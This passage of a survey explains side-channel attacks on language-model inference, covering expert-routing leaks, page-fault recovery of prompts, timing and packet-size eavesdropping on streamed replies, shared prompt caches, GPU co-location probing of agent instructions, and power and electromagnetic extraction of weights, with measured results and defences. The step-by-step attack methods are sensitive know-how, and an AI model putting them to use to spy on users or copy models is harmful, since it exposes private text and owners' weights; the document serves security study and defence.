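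On an ordinary processor, the experts run one after another, and an expert with more tokens takes longer. A spy on the same core can find where each expert starts and stops by monitoring how heavily the victim uses the core's caches. Estimates of the experts' loads made this way had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loads. To find which experts are active as the model generates its reply, the spy asks the operating system to move one page of each expert's weights out of memory, waits while the model produces a token, and then times how long each page takes to read. The pages that the victim has used are back in memory and load quickly. This method identified the active experts with 99.2% accuracy, but it requires the spy and the victim to share those pages.

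On an NVIDIA A6000 graphics chip, the loads estimated from the performance counters had a correlation of 0.993 with the true loads. For the reply, the spy used the TLB, a small memory that stores recent address translations, to identify which blocks of weights the victim had recently touched, with 94.3% accuracy. Most errors arose because neighbouring experts shared a block. If experts 60 and 62 both ran, for example, expert 61 could appear to have run too.

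In complete attacks on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the attacker inferred private details in medical prompts with 99.8% accuracy on both the CPU and the GPU. The attacker also recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's replies on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Many of the wrong tokens were close to the correct ones, such as "home" for "house".

The prompt result depends on favourable conditions. The prompts were short synthetic health records that all followed a template the attacker had trained on. When the text was free-form and the attacker had the true loads, the attacker picked the right illness out of 116 for 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones, still far above the 0.9% expected from guessing. The attacker also recovered less of the replies after training on a different subject. For example, an attacker trained on financial answers recovered 76% of the tokens in medical ones.

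Noise from three other users of the same model on the same machine reduced accuracy at identifying active experts to 81.4% on the processor and 68.3% on the graphics chip. The noise did not affect performance counter readings, because the counters record each program's work separately.

Having fewer and larger experts reduces the leak. TinyMixtral has four experts per layer and runs two, which gives only six possible pairs per layer. For short free-form prompts, the attack identified the illness 9.5% of the time. Ding and colleagues suggest three defences: making experts less specialised, running them in random order, and restricting access to performance counters. They did not test these defences, and less specialised experts may make the model worse.

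Which experts a model uses can expose its training data as well as users' text. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's pattern of expert use is a lasting fingerprint of its training data, and that an attacker can extract this fingerprint through ordinary queries.

### How crowding changes the running time

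The time needed to process a group of tokens can vary even when each token requires the same amount of arithmetic. Suppose four chips hold one expert each, and a group of tokens makes 400 visits to experts. The layer takes 100 units of time if each expert receives 100 visits, but 250 units if one expert receives 250, because the other chips must wait for that expert to finish. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025), which proposes a routing method, therefore treats the most heavily loaded expert as determining the whole model's latency.

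Crowding tokens onto a few experts slows the computation even on a single chip. Tao and colleagues measured this on an NVIDIA B300 while working on Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's software for training language models. They put 16 experts on the chip and divided 65,536 rows among them in 100 ways, from almost even to highly concentrated. Each row represents one token sent to one expert, so the total arithmetic was always the same. Median throughput, as a share of a reference rate, fell from about 96% for the most even divisions to 89% for the most concentrated, which means the same work took about 8% longer.

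The experiment shows that the router's choices can affect running time even when the amount of arithmetic is fixed and no chip has to wait for another. It doesn't show that anyone could identify a text from the delay, because the divisions were artificial and the researchers were studying speed. Two divisions with the same maximum load could also take different times, so maximum load alone doesn't determine the delay.

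### Fixed expert capacity

One way to make the work uniform is to give each expert a fixed capacity. If $T$ tokens each visit $K$ of $N$ experts, the average load is $TK/N$, and the system gives every expert room for

$$C = \left\lceil c\,\frac{TK}{N} \right\rceil$$

rows, where $c$ is the capacity factor. An expert with fewer tokens processes empty rows to make up the difference. If it has more, the system drops the excess, and those tokens go on to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

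Tao and colleagues give an example with four experts, two on each of two chips, which receive 5, 1, 3 and 3 visits. With a capacity of three rows per expert, each chip sets aside six rows whatever the router chooses. Two visits to the first expert are dropped, while two of the second expert's rows stay empty. A larger capacity means fewer dropped visits but more empty rows.

Whether padding slows the computation depends on the size of the job. In a test with a capacity factor of 1.25, the padded method was faster than processing only the real rows for jobs of up to about 4,000 rows, because hardware handles regular shapes efficiently. At about 128,000 rows, it took 28.9% longer. Services that process small groups of tokens might therefore be able to make their work uniform with little slowdown, although these tests used a training system and one size of expert.

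The amount of work can vary even with a capacity limit. Olmo-core reserves a fixed amount of memory for incoming tokens but processes only the rows that contain real data. It also shares one limit among all the experts on a chip, so a busy expert can use space the others leave unused. Both measures reduce waste, but the computation still depends on how the router assigns tokens.

Dropping tokens can also make one user's output depend on another user's input when a service processes their text together. If one user's tokens fill an expert, another user's tokens may lose that expert's contribution. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different leak, cites earlier attacks that exploited this to drop, and even steal, tokens from other users in the same group.

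The system can avoid dropping tokens by giving every expert room for every token, but this multiplies the experts' arithmetic by $N/K$, which is 64/6, or almost 11, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The same increase applies when a model generates a reply one token at a time for a single user, because hiding which six experts process each token would require running all 64. This would remove the saving in computation that a mixture of experts is meant to provide.

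A compromise that takes less computation is to pad each expert only up to the largest load in its layer. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) tested this with a model that reads DNA. Outside servers run the experts on encrypted tokens they cannot read, but the number of tokens each expert receives remains visible. An observer could use these counts to identify which of 16 organisms the DNA came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding reduced this accuracy to 8.9% and increased the time for a 1,024-token sequence from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds. The largest load in each layer still depends on the input, so a small leak remains possible.

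### Recovering text from active neurons

Language-model software can make a similar saving in a model without experts. Each transformer layer has a pair of fully connected layers, which might expand 4,096 numbers to 16,384 neurons and then reduce them back to 4,096. If a neuron's output is zero, its weights in the second layer have no effect, so the software can skip reading them. In the ReLU-type models that Jo and colleagues examined, the average neuron was active for about 1.5% to 26% of tokens.

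They attacked PowerInfer, a program that uses this shortcut, inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. Like SGX, TDX encrypts memory but still lets the host computer help manage memory pages. The host can block a page and receives a fault when the program next needs it. One neuron's weights take 6 or 8 kilobytes in the models tested, more than a 4-kilobyte page, so a fault usually shows whether a particular neuron was active.

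The attacker controls the host and has a copy of the model's weights, but can't send it any queries. The attack has four steps:

1. Watch the virtual machine load the model from disk, and work out which pages hold which neurons' weights.
2. Choose up to 100 neurons in the first layer whose activity best distinguishes one token from another.
3. Block their pages while the victim uses the model, and record which ones cause faults for each token. Faults on pages of program code mark where one token ends and the next begins.
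4. Recover the text from left to right. At each position, use the copy of the model to rank the possible next tokens by probability, and take the first whose pattern of active neurons matches the recording.

Fifteen neurons can produce $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ patterns, just enough to give each token in a vocabulary of 32,000 its own pattern. In practice, some tokens share a pattern, so the attack usually needs more neurons or must use the ranking to choose between them.

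Jo and colleagues tested five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Gemma, on five sets of prompts. With 100 neurons, the recovered prompts and replies scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so a user would be unlikely to notice. With fewer neurons, the mistakes tended to be plausible substitutions, such as "19 April 2001" for "19 April 1984".

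The researchers had to modify some of the systems they attacked. Llama 2 and Gemma do not use ReLU and produce few exact zeros, so the researchers set the smallest half of the activations to zero. PowerInfer can also predict which neurons will be active and skip the others. The researchers switched this feature off because it makes the model less accurate and predictors weren't available for every model. A predictor's choices would also depend on the input, but the researchers did not measure how much those choices reveal.

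Fine-tuning the models on private data offered limited protection. An attacker with only the public weights still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five models after monitoring 200 neurons. Moving the busiest half of the neurons to a graphics chip, where the attacker couldn't see them, reduced the score to 0.03 for OPT, a model with very sparse activity. However, the attacker still got perfect scores on three of the other models with 50 neurons.

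The simplest defence is to compute every neuron, which can mean losing up to a twofold speedup. Running the whole model on a graphics chip would also stop this particular attack. The owner could also shuffle the positions of the weights in the model file and encrypt it, so that the host can't tell which page belongs to which neuron. But the arrangement would stay the same between requests, so an attacker who could send their own prompts might work it out. Oblivious RAM would keep changing the arrangement, but with more overhead. Jo and colleagues did not test any of these defences.

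## What does generating and serving text reveal even when each step is fixed?

A dense language model, one without experts, performs the same sequence of operations for every token if its software computes every neuron. But it repeats them for each token of the reply, and when it stops depends on the text it has generated. The duration of a whole request can therefore depend on secret text even though no single step does.

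Generation has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply. It also stores a key and a value for each token, which are lists of numbers that later tokens need for attention. This store is called the KV cache, and it is separate from the processor's cache. In the second phase, decoding, the model adds one token at a time. If the text already has $n$ tokens, attention for the next one takes about $4d^2 + 2nd$ multiply-adds per layer. This number depends on the token's position, not its content.

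Decoding ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. If prefill for a prompt of $\ell$ tokens takes $T_1(\ell)$, and each later token takes roughly $\tau$, a reply of $m$ tokens takes

$$T \approx T_1(\ell) + (m-1)\,\tau.$$

If an operator declares the lengths $\ell$ and $m$ public, serving the request meets the definition of data-independent execution. But $m$ depends on what the user asked, so declaring it public means accepting that it leaks information about the request.

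### The length of the reply

The same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others. Tower, a translation model, needs about twice as many for Korean as for its other languages. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used this difference to work out which language a user was translating into. Their eavesdropper could see only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the total response time. The eavesdropper estimated the number of tokens from the time, calculated the bytes per token and the ratio of output length to input length, and compared both with profiles built from 1,000 translations into each language.

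After 50 translations by the same user, the attack's average precision was 83% for Tower, which had nine possible languages, and 76% and 81% for two other models, which had twelve. It always identified Chinese and Russian correctly, but its precision for Spanish was between 52% and 68%.

Reply length can also reveal a model's decision. When a model classifies a text and explains its answer, the explanations for one class are often longer. Zhang and colleagues measured the response times of OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet and used them to tell two classes apart with 74.7% success, compared with 50% for guessing.

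The direct countermeasure is to pad every reply to the longest expected time. For translation, this increased response time by an average of 93% for Tower and about 13% for the other two models, whose token counts vary less between languages. Also hiding the size of the text required 67% to 108% more bytes.

Padding adds far more delay in open-ended chat. At 20 milliseconds per token, a service that allowed replies of up to 2,000 tokens would have to make every user wait 40 seconds. Rounding each reply up to the next multiple of 250 tokens would add less delay, but the eight possible lengths would reveal up to three bits of information per reply.

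Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model for an explanation of exactly 60 words. The attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o, but rose slightly for Google's Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%. Models don't reliably keep to a word count, so such an instruction can't replace padding by the server.

### Speculative decoding

A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. Speculative decoding uses this to produce text faster, as Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, explain:

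1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass.
3. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, supplies its own token there, and the process repeats.

The speed now depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the large model accepts each of $k$ drafted tokens with probability $a$, independently of the others, and adds one token of its own per round. The average round then produces

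$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k$$

tokens. With four drafted tokens, this comes to 4.1 if $a = 0.9$ and 1.9 if $a = 0.5$. The rounds take equally long, so the predictable text arrives about twice as fast.

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper on the network can therefore estimate the speed of generation from the time between packets. Carlini and Nasr first looked for signs that commercial services used such shortcuts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 generated easy and hard replies at the same speed. A preview of its successor was 10% faster on easy replies than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy ones. Carlini and Nasr did not know which technique OpenAI had adopted.

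They then tried to tell apart two known prompts, one asking for the first 50 numbers and the other for 50 random numbers. Accuracy was 94.7% with GPT-3.5, the model least vulnerable to the attack. It was only 60% at first with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token added about 150 bytes to the packet, so they could count the tokens from its size and correct the timings, which raised accuracy to 100%.

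Telling which of two known prompts a user sent is much easier than spying on an ordinary conversation. In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, the attack distinguished medical questions from programming questions with about 80% accuracy after one reply. In another test, it identified a story's language from ten options about 49% of the time. Both tests used packet sizes as well as timing. The timing patterns can also go out of date. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

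An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker adds a question asking whether its first digit is 7. Carlini and Nasr found a wording to which the small model always drafted "no", while the large model answered correctly 97% of the time. If the digit is 7, the large model rejects the draft and the second token comes late. The attacker can then move on to the next digit without seeing a reply. The researchers demonstrated this only on open models they ran themselves. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies how an attacker can use the same mechanism to slow the service down, by choosing inputs that make drafts fail.

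Timing may be a weaker signal than these results suggest. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked a server more than 1,500 miles away. Using the gaps between packets, they were right 14.4% of the time, or 6.4% when they simulated a busy server, compared with 2% for guessing. Using packet sizes, they were right 77.6% of the time whatever the load, because a round that accepts more tokens sends more bytes. These figures are for a setting that makes replies vary little from run to run, and accuracy from packet sizes fell to 24% when replies varied more.

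Sending tokens at fixed intervals hides how fast the model generates them. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. Carlini and Nasr calculated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. The end of the stream would still reveal the length of the reply.

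Switching speculation off removes the leak at its source but gives up a speed-up of two to five times. If a service did this only for sensitive requests, the slow, steady text would reveal which requests were sensitive. Switching speculation off for a whole account, or for a whole service such as a medical chatbot, would be safer.

### Packet sizes on an encrypted connection

Web encryption hides a message's content but adds only a constant number of bytes to its length. If a service streams one token per packet, the packet for "diagnosis" is six bytes longer than the packet for "yes". According to Wei and colleagues, an attack published in 2024 by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed about 27% of replies from token lengths. *NetEcho* (2025) also recovers parts of replies from streamed traffic.

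In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an internet provider or a government could pick out everyone discussing a particular topic. They wrote 100 questions about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

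The researchers scored each classifier by its average precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flagged. Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

Most of the signal came from sizes. One type of classifier scored an average of 89% across the 28 models using sizes alone and 71% using timings alone. For Mistral Large, the scores were 100% and 64%. Timing mattered more for services that send tokens in groups. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, timings alone gave a score of 83%, slightly higher than sizes alone.

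McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching at least 20% of the target conversations. The classifier therefore raised no false alarms in the test, but the reported figures imply that the test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would be a rate of more than four in 10,000, which would cut precision to about 10% if the classifier caught half of the target conversations. The experiment shows that topics leave recognisable patterns, but it is too small to show that mass surveillance would be almost free of false alarms. The researchers advise interpreting the results conservatively.

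They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which defences worked unusually badly:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Inserting fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

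For most of the other models they tried, groups of five or more tokens removed the majority of the risk.

Several providers introduced protections after the researchers contacted them in June 2025: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI added a field of random text of variable length to its streamed messages, Microsoft's Azure service copied this, and Mistral did something similar. Other providers declined to act or had not replied by November 2025.

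Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, although the classifier still scored 92.9% there. Microsoft could still be right, because a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms when the topic is rare. But the padding is random, so an eavesdropper who watches the same person ask about the same topic repeatedly can average some of it away.

Padding every packet to the same size is more reliable. Wei and colleagues found that padding the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes made their own attack no better than guessing. This multiplies the amount of text data by 230, but a 500-token reply sent at one token per packet would still be only about half a megabyte. To hide everything visible on the network, a service would also have to send these packets at fixed intervals and pad the number of packets.

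Eavesdropping is still effective where such measures are absent. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected the encrypted traffic of 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six types. They hosted the models themselves, so they didn't test the padding that commercial services have added.

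### Prompts that someone else has already sent

Someone watching the victim's connection can exploit the leaks described so far. A cache shared between customers can also expose prompts to another customer who only sends their own requests. Many services keep the KV cache of a prompt for a few minutes or longer. If a new prompt starts with the same text, the server reuses the stored keys and values, and the reply's first token arrives sooner. This works only for matching beginnings, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

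Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for shared caches as follows:

1. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. A second account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measures the time to the first token.
3. For comparison, the researchers also time completely new random prompts.
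4. They collect 250 times of each kind and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

The researchers required a timing difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. In September and October 2024, they found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of these at least one model shared its cache among all customers. One such model was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results, and OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model.

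A fast reply confirms a guess about how someone's prompt began. Gu and colleagues could not use such replies to extract an unknown prompt token by token, because they could not reliably detect one extra matching token. Each test also puts the attacker's guess into the cache, which spoils any repeat measurement. Detection became unreliable for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues suggest the greatest risk may be to prompts built from a known template with a space for private details.

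Chu, Shen and colleagues are more pessimistic in a later paper, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), which lists attacks that report recovering prompts with roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Gu and colleagues had judged one of these attacks unrealistic because it ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements.

Giving each user a separate cache stops users from detecting one another's prompts. Gu and colleagues expected this to have little effect on performance, since two users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Chu and colleagues found that how often this happens depends on the data. In one set of conversations, 25% of the cache could be reused between users and only 7% within a single user's requests. In another set, 9% could be reused between users and 31% within a single user's requests. Separating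 the caches increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% for a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion.

A service could instead keep a shared cache and delay the fast replies. Users would lose most of the speedup from caching, which can cut the time to the first token by up to 73%, but the provider would still save computation.

Chu and colleagues propose SafeKV, a system that shares only the parts of prompts that seem harmless. It treats each new block of text as private until a series of checks, from simple pattern matching to a large language model, has cleared it. It also makes a shared block private again if the pattern of requests looks like an attack. Compared with separate caches, it reduced the added delay by up to 41% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests. Its protection depends on the classifier, and its categories of personal data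 include names, bank accounts and browsing records but not illnesses, so it might clear a question about symptoms for sharing.

### Sharing a machine with other users

Servers also save time by processing several users' requests in one batch. With continuous batching, each pass through the model adds one token to every reply in the batch, and new requests can join after any pass. The time between one user's tokens therefore depends partly on how many other requests are in the batch and how long their texts are.

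Batching makes some attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's time per token could more than double with the load on OpenAI's servers. They partly corrected for this by sending their own requests at the same time as the victim's. They expect reply length to remain visible under continuous batching, since each pass still adds one token, but they tested the open models with one request at a time.

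The order in which a server handles requests can also leak information. Some servers prioritise the request with the longest cached beginning. In the PromptPeek attack, the attacker sends several guesses at another user's prompt and sees which one the server answers first, so small random delays may not hide a match. Giving each user a separate cache would hide it, because other users' prompts would no longer affect the order. Serving requests in order of arrival would also remove this signal, but would reduce cache reuse. Giving each customer a separate machine would stop other customers' requests from affecting the timing at all, but would lose the efficiency of batching their requests together.

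An attacker can learn about a request by running a program on the same graphics chip, without contacting the service. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents whose private instructions tell them either to act immediately or to ask for approval first. Knowing which would help an attacker find an agent to manipulate. The instructions were in the KV cache before the measurement began, and the text that followed was identical in both cases. But the cached instructions influenced which experts ran for that text, which changed the timing of the attacker's own small programs on the chip.

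The attack identified the setting with 94.17% accuracy in its main test. It was right 89% of the time even on tasks where both settings led to the same decision. The conditions favoured the attacker, because no third user was active and the attacker knew the exact task and both possible instructions. The measurements also raised the agent's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which its operator might notice. Fu and colleagues found that the attack no longer worked if a separate program applied the approval rule after the model had run. That program needs trustworthy information about what each action does and whether the user has authorised it.

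Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with each token. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred private facts from this state even after a conversation had moved on to public topics. Each number mixes contributions from many tokens, so an operator can't delete one sentence from the state or divide the state into private and shareable blocks as SafeKV does with a KV cache. The safest policy is to keep the whole state private to its user and discard it when the session ends.

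Power readings can reveal information in a model's private state. On a graphics chip divided between customers, an attacker with an ordinary account used power readings for the whole chip to infer a user's age while the model processed only public text. The attack required repeated requests and session identifiers that the service provided. In a separate experiment, researchers with physical access to a device recovered private facts from its power draw as it read the recurrent state, even though the schedule of operations was fixed.

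## Does power still depend on the data when every operation is fixed?

Suppose a chip multiplies an input of 3 by a secret weight and stores the product in a register that starts at zero. A weight of 5 gives 15, or 01111 in binary, and a weight of 8 gives 24, or 11000. On a constant-time multiplier, both multiplications take the same time. But the register switches four bits from 0 to 1 to store 15 and only two to store 24, so storing 15 uses slightly more energy.

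Switching activity, the number of bits that change from one clock cycle to the next, is the main source of data-dependent power. It depends on both the old and new values in the register. If a register holds 7 (00111), storing 15 (01111) flips one bit, while storing 24 (11000) flips all five and uses more energy.

An attacker must therefore work out which power model fits the circuit. As Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *BarraCUDA*, Hamming weight (the number of ones) usually fits when a value travels along a shared set of wires, and Hamming distance (the number of flipped bits) fits when a new value overwrites an old one in a register.

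### Finding a weight by correlation

Several power readings with different known inputs can identify a weight, but a single reading can't, because many products contain the same number of ones. The table below gives invented readings for a chip whose secret weight is 5. Each stored one adds 1 unit of power, and each reading has a small error.

| Input | Measured power | Ones if the weight is 5 | Ones if the weight is 7 | Ones if the weight is 8 |
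| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 4.9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 2.2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Correlation with measured power | | 0.96 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The correct guess, 5, stands out, but 10 fits just as well because doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place to the left. The attacker can tell the two apart at the next step, when the chip adds a second product to the running total.

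Real measurements contain far more noise. If the predicted power has a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correlation for the correct guess is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

With $n$ traces, a wrong guess that has no real connection to the power still shows a chance correlation of around $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the correct guess to exceed that by a factor of four when the noise is large, the attacker needs about

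$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{s}\right)^2$$

traces. If the noise is 100 times as large as the signal, that comes to 160,000. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces, so moving the probe closer can save the attacker a great deal of time.

### Constant-time code on a small chip

Maji and colleagues tried this attack on their own constant-time multiplication for the ATmega328P. They measured the chip's current while it multiplied a fixed weight by inputs from 0 to 255, then compared the traces with the Hamming weight of each byte of the product. They recovered the weight's sign from the most significant byte and its magnitude from the least significant byte.

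The constant-time ReLU also leaked, because its masks for negative and positive numbers differ in all eight bits, the largest possible difference in Hamming weight. In a $t$-test comparing positive and negative inputs, the statistic exceeded the threshold of 4.5 after about 25 measurements. Anyone who can measure the chip's current can still learn which neurons were active.

The ATmega328P is an easy target because it processes eight bits at a time, the researchers kept its other components idle, and a trigger signal marked the start and end of each computation.

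### What parallel multipliers hide

An accelerator performs many multiplications at once, and a sensor on its power line measures their combined power consumption. Brosch and colleagues studied how many parallel multiplications it takes to hide a weight. In their design, each multiply-accumulate unit computes one neuron of a fully connected layer, so in each cycle all the units receive the same input but use different weights. An attacker can't test every combination of weights across all the units, so they have to guess the weights of one unit and treat the rest as noise.

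The units share an input, so their power is partly correlated, and a wrong guess for one unit may match the total better than the correct guess does. The attacker can't fully average away the other units' power with more traces, as they could if it were unrelated to the guess. In a simulation without measurement noise, wrong guesses overtook the correct one at about 15 parallel units, or about ten for the first multiplication, where the products are most alike.

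The limit was lower on real hardware. Brosch and colleagues built the design on an FPGA and slowed it to 1 MHz, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the power line blur neighbouring clock cycles. About 20,000 traces were enough to recover two weights with a single unit, but 100,000 traces did not reveal any weight correctly with eight or more units. They conclude that an attacker would need a local electromagnetic probe that picks up only a few units, four or fewer on their FPGA.

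This is good evidence that whole-chip power hides individual weights in this kind of design. It doesn't establish a general limit of eight units, because other chips divide the work differently and some attackers can collect far more than 100,000 traces.

### Weights on graphics chips

The BarraCUDA attack was the first to extract weights from a graphics chip through a physical side channel. Horvath and colleagues attacked two NVIDIA boards made for products such as cameras and drones, the Jetson Nano with 128 cores and the Jetson Orin Nano with 1,024. They removed the heatsinks and held a small electromagnetic probe beside capacitors near the chip.

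On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, which they had filled with random weights. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and recovering some of them took up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took ten days. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 8-bit weights from the first layer. Each needed about 300,000 traces on average, and at most 3 million.

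Both chips do far more work in parallel than the FPGA on which Brosch and colleagues' attack failed. One likely reason the attack on them still worked is that a graphics chip's threads process different parts of an image at the same time. Their power is then less closely tied to the weight under attack and behaves more like ordinary noise, which millions of traces can average out. Processing 16 images at once instead of one raised the number of threads from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough, because the chip can run only a limited number of threads at a time.

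The attack would be hard to extend to a whole network. Calculating each 16-bit weight from the recorded traces took six minutes, so a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although many machines could share the work. With 8-bit weights, the chip usually adds four products before it stores the total. The attacker must then guess four weights together, which gives about 4 billion combinations, or arrange for three of the four inputs to be zero. Setting inputs to zero is easy in the first layer, where the attacker chooses them directly, but much harder in later layers. Shuffling or masking the calculations would make the attack harder still, but would also slow the network somewhat.

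Kraken, a 2026 attack also led by Horvath, turned parallelism to the attacker's advantage. It targets Tensor Cores, the circuits that modern graphics chips use to multiply matrices. In the network that Horvath and colleagues attacked, a single instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 sets of inputs, all of which the attacker knows. For each guess of a weight, the attacker can therefore predict the bit flips in all 16 results and add them up:

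$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathrm{HD}(s_i, s_i').$$

Here $s_i$ is a register's old value, $s_i'$ is its new value and HD is the Hamming distance between them. These 16 calculations share a weight, which strengthens the signal, unlike Brosch and colleagues' parallel units, which used different secret weights and so obscured one another.

Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. Each weight affects the power at several moments during one inference, and combining three of those moments reduced the number of traces to about 10,000 for one weight. The attack still relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero.

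The researchers also tried to extract weights from a distance, targeting the language model Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090 graphics card. They used the setup that had detected emissions through glass from 100 centimetres away, and assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and was looking for the remaining one. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They describe this as evidence of a leak that is not yet practical to exploit.

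### From a few weights to a whole model

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with BarraCUDA and Kraken, argues that copying a whole network this way is much harder than those earlier results suggest. The paper simulates an attacker who can see the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step, without noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of a trained eight-layer image classifier exactly.

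Rounding is one reason the attacker can't tell some weights from slightly larger or smaller ones. The classifier used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced 1/128 apart between 8 and 16. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the total rounds back to 8. No bits in the total flip, and none would flip if the weight were slightly larger or smaller. Running totals tend to grow as a neuron adds more products, so this affects the last weights in a long sum most.

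The attack also depends on a wide range of values, but values tend to vary less in a network's deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues found that real photographs gave better results than the random inputs used in earlier attacks, because the photographs produced more varied values in those layers. They also found that a network with random weights, such as the one in BarraCUDA, is a poor substitute for a trained one.

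An attacker may not need exact weights, though. Rounding hides small differences between weights from the attacker, but it also stops many of those differences from affecting the network's answers. With about 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues made a copy that classified images about as accurately as the original, which was 84.45% accurate. The number of traces needed grew quickly with depth. An 11-layer network took 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer one. The computing alone for the 21-layer network cost more than $5,000. A partial copy can still be useful, because an attacker who has the early layers needs less data to train the rest.

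The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation equivalent to 850 bit flips, a level they chose because it reproduced BarraCUDA's results. If each of the 16 bits in a register flips half the time, the signal has a standard deviation of 2 bit flips, and the earlier formula gives a rough minimum of about 2.9 million traces.

The simulated attacker had 12.24 million traces. When the network had random weights and the attacker knew all the earlier weights, they recovered 86% of the first layer exactly. On a trained network, where each guess relied on the attacker's own earlier guesses, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer and 1.74% of the second.

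This is strong evidence against copying a large model with the BarraCUDA method, but other methods may do better. The simulation used one position of each sliding grid of weights at a time, while Kraken combines several calculations that share a weight. Qaiss and colleagues studied only floating-point networks and suggest that integer ones may be easier to copy.

### Reading words from a language model's last layer

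A user's text can be exposed even when a model's weights are hard to steal. Many people run language models whose weights are public, so an attacker can first study an identical model on their own device. The victim's device may process each private text only once, but after that study a single trace may be enough to recover it.

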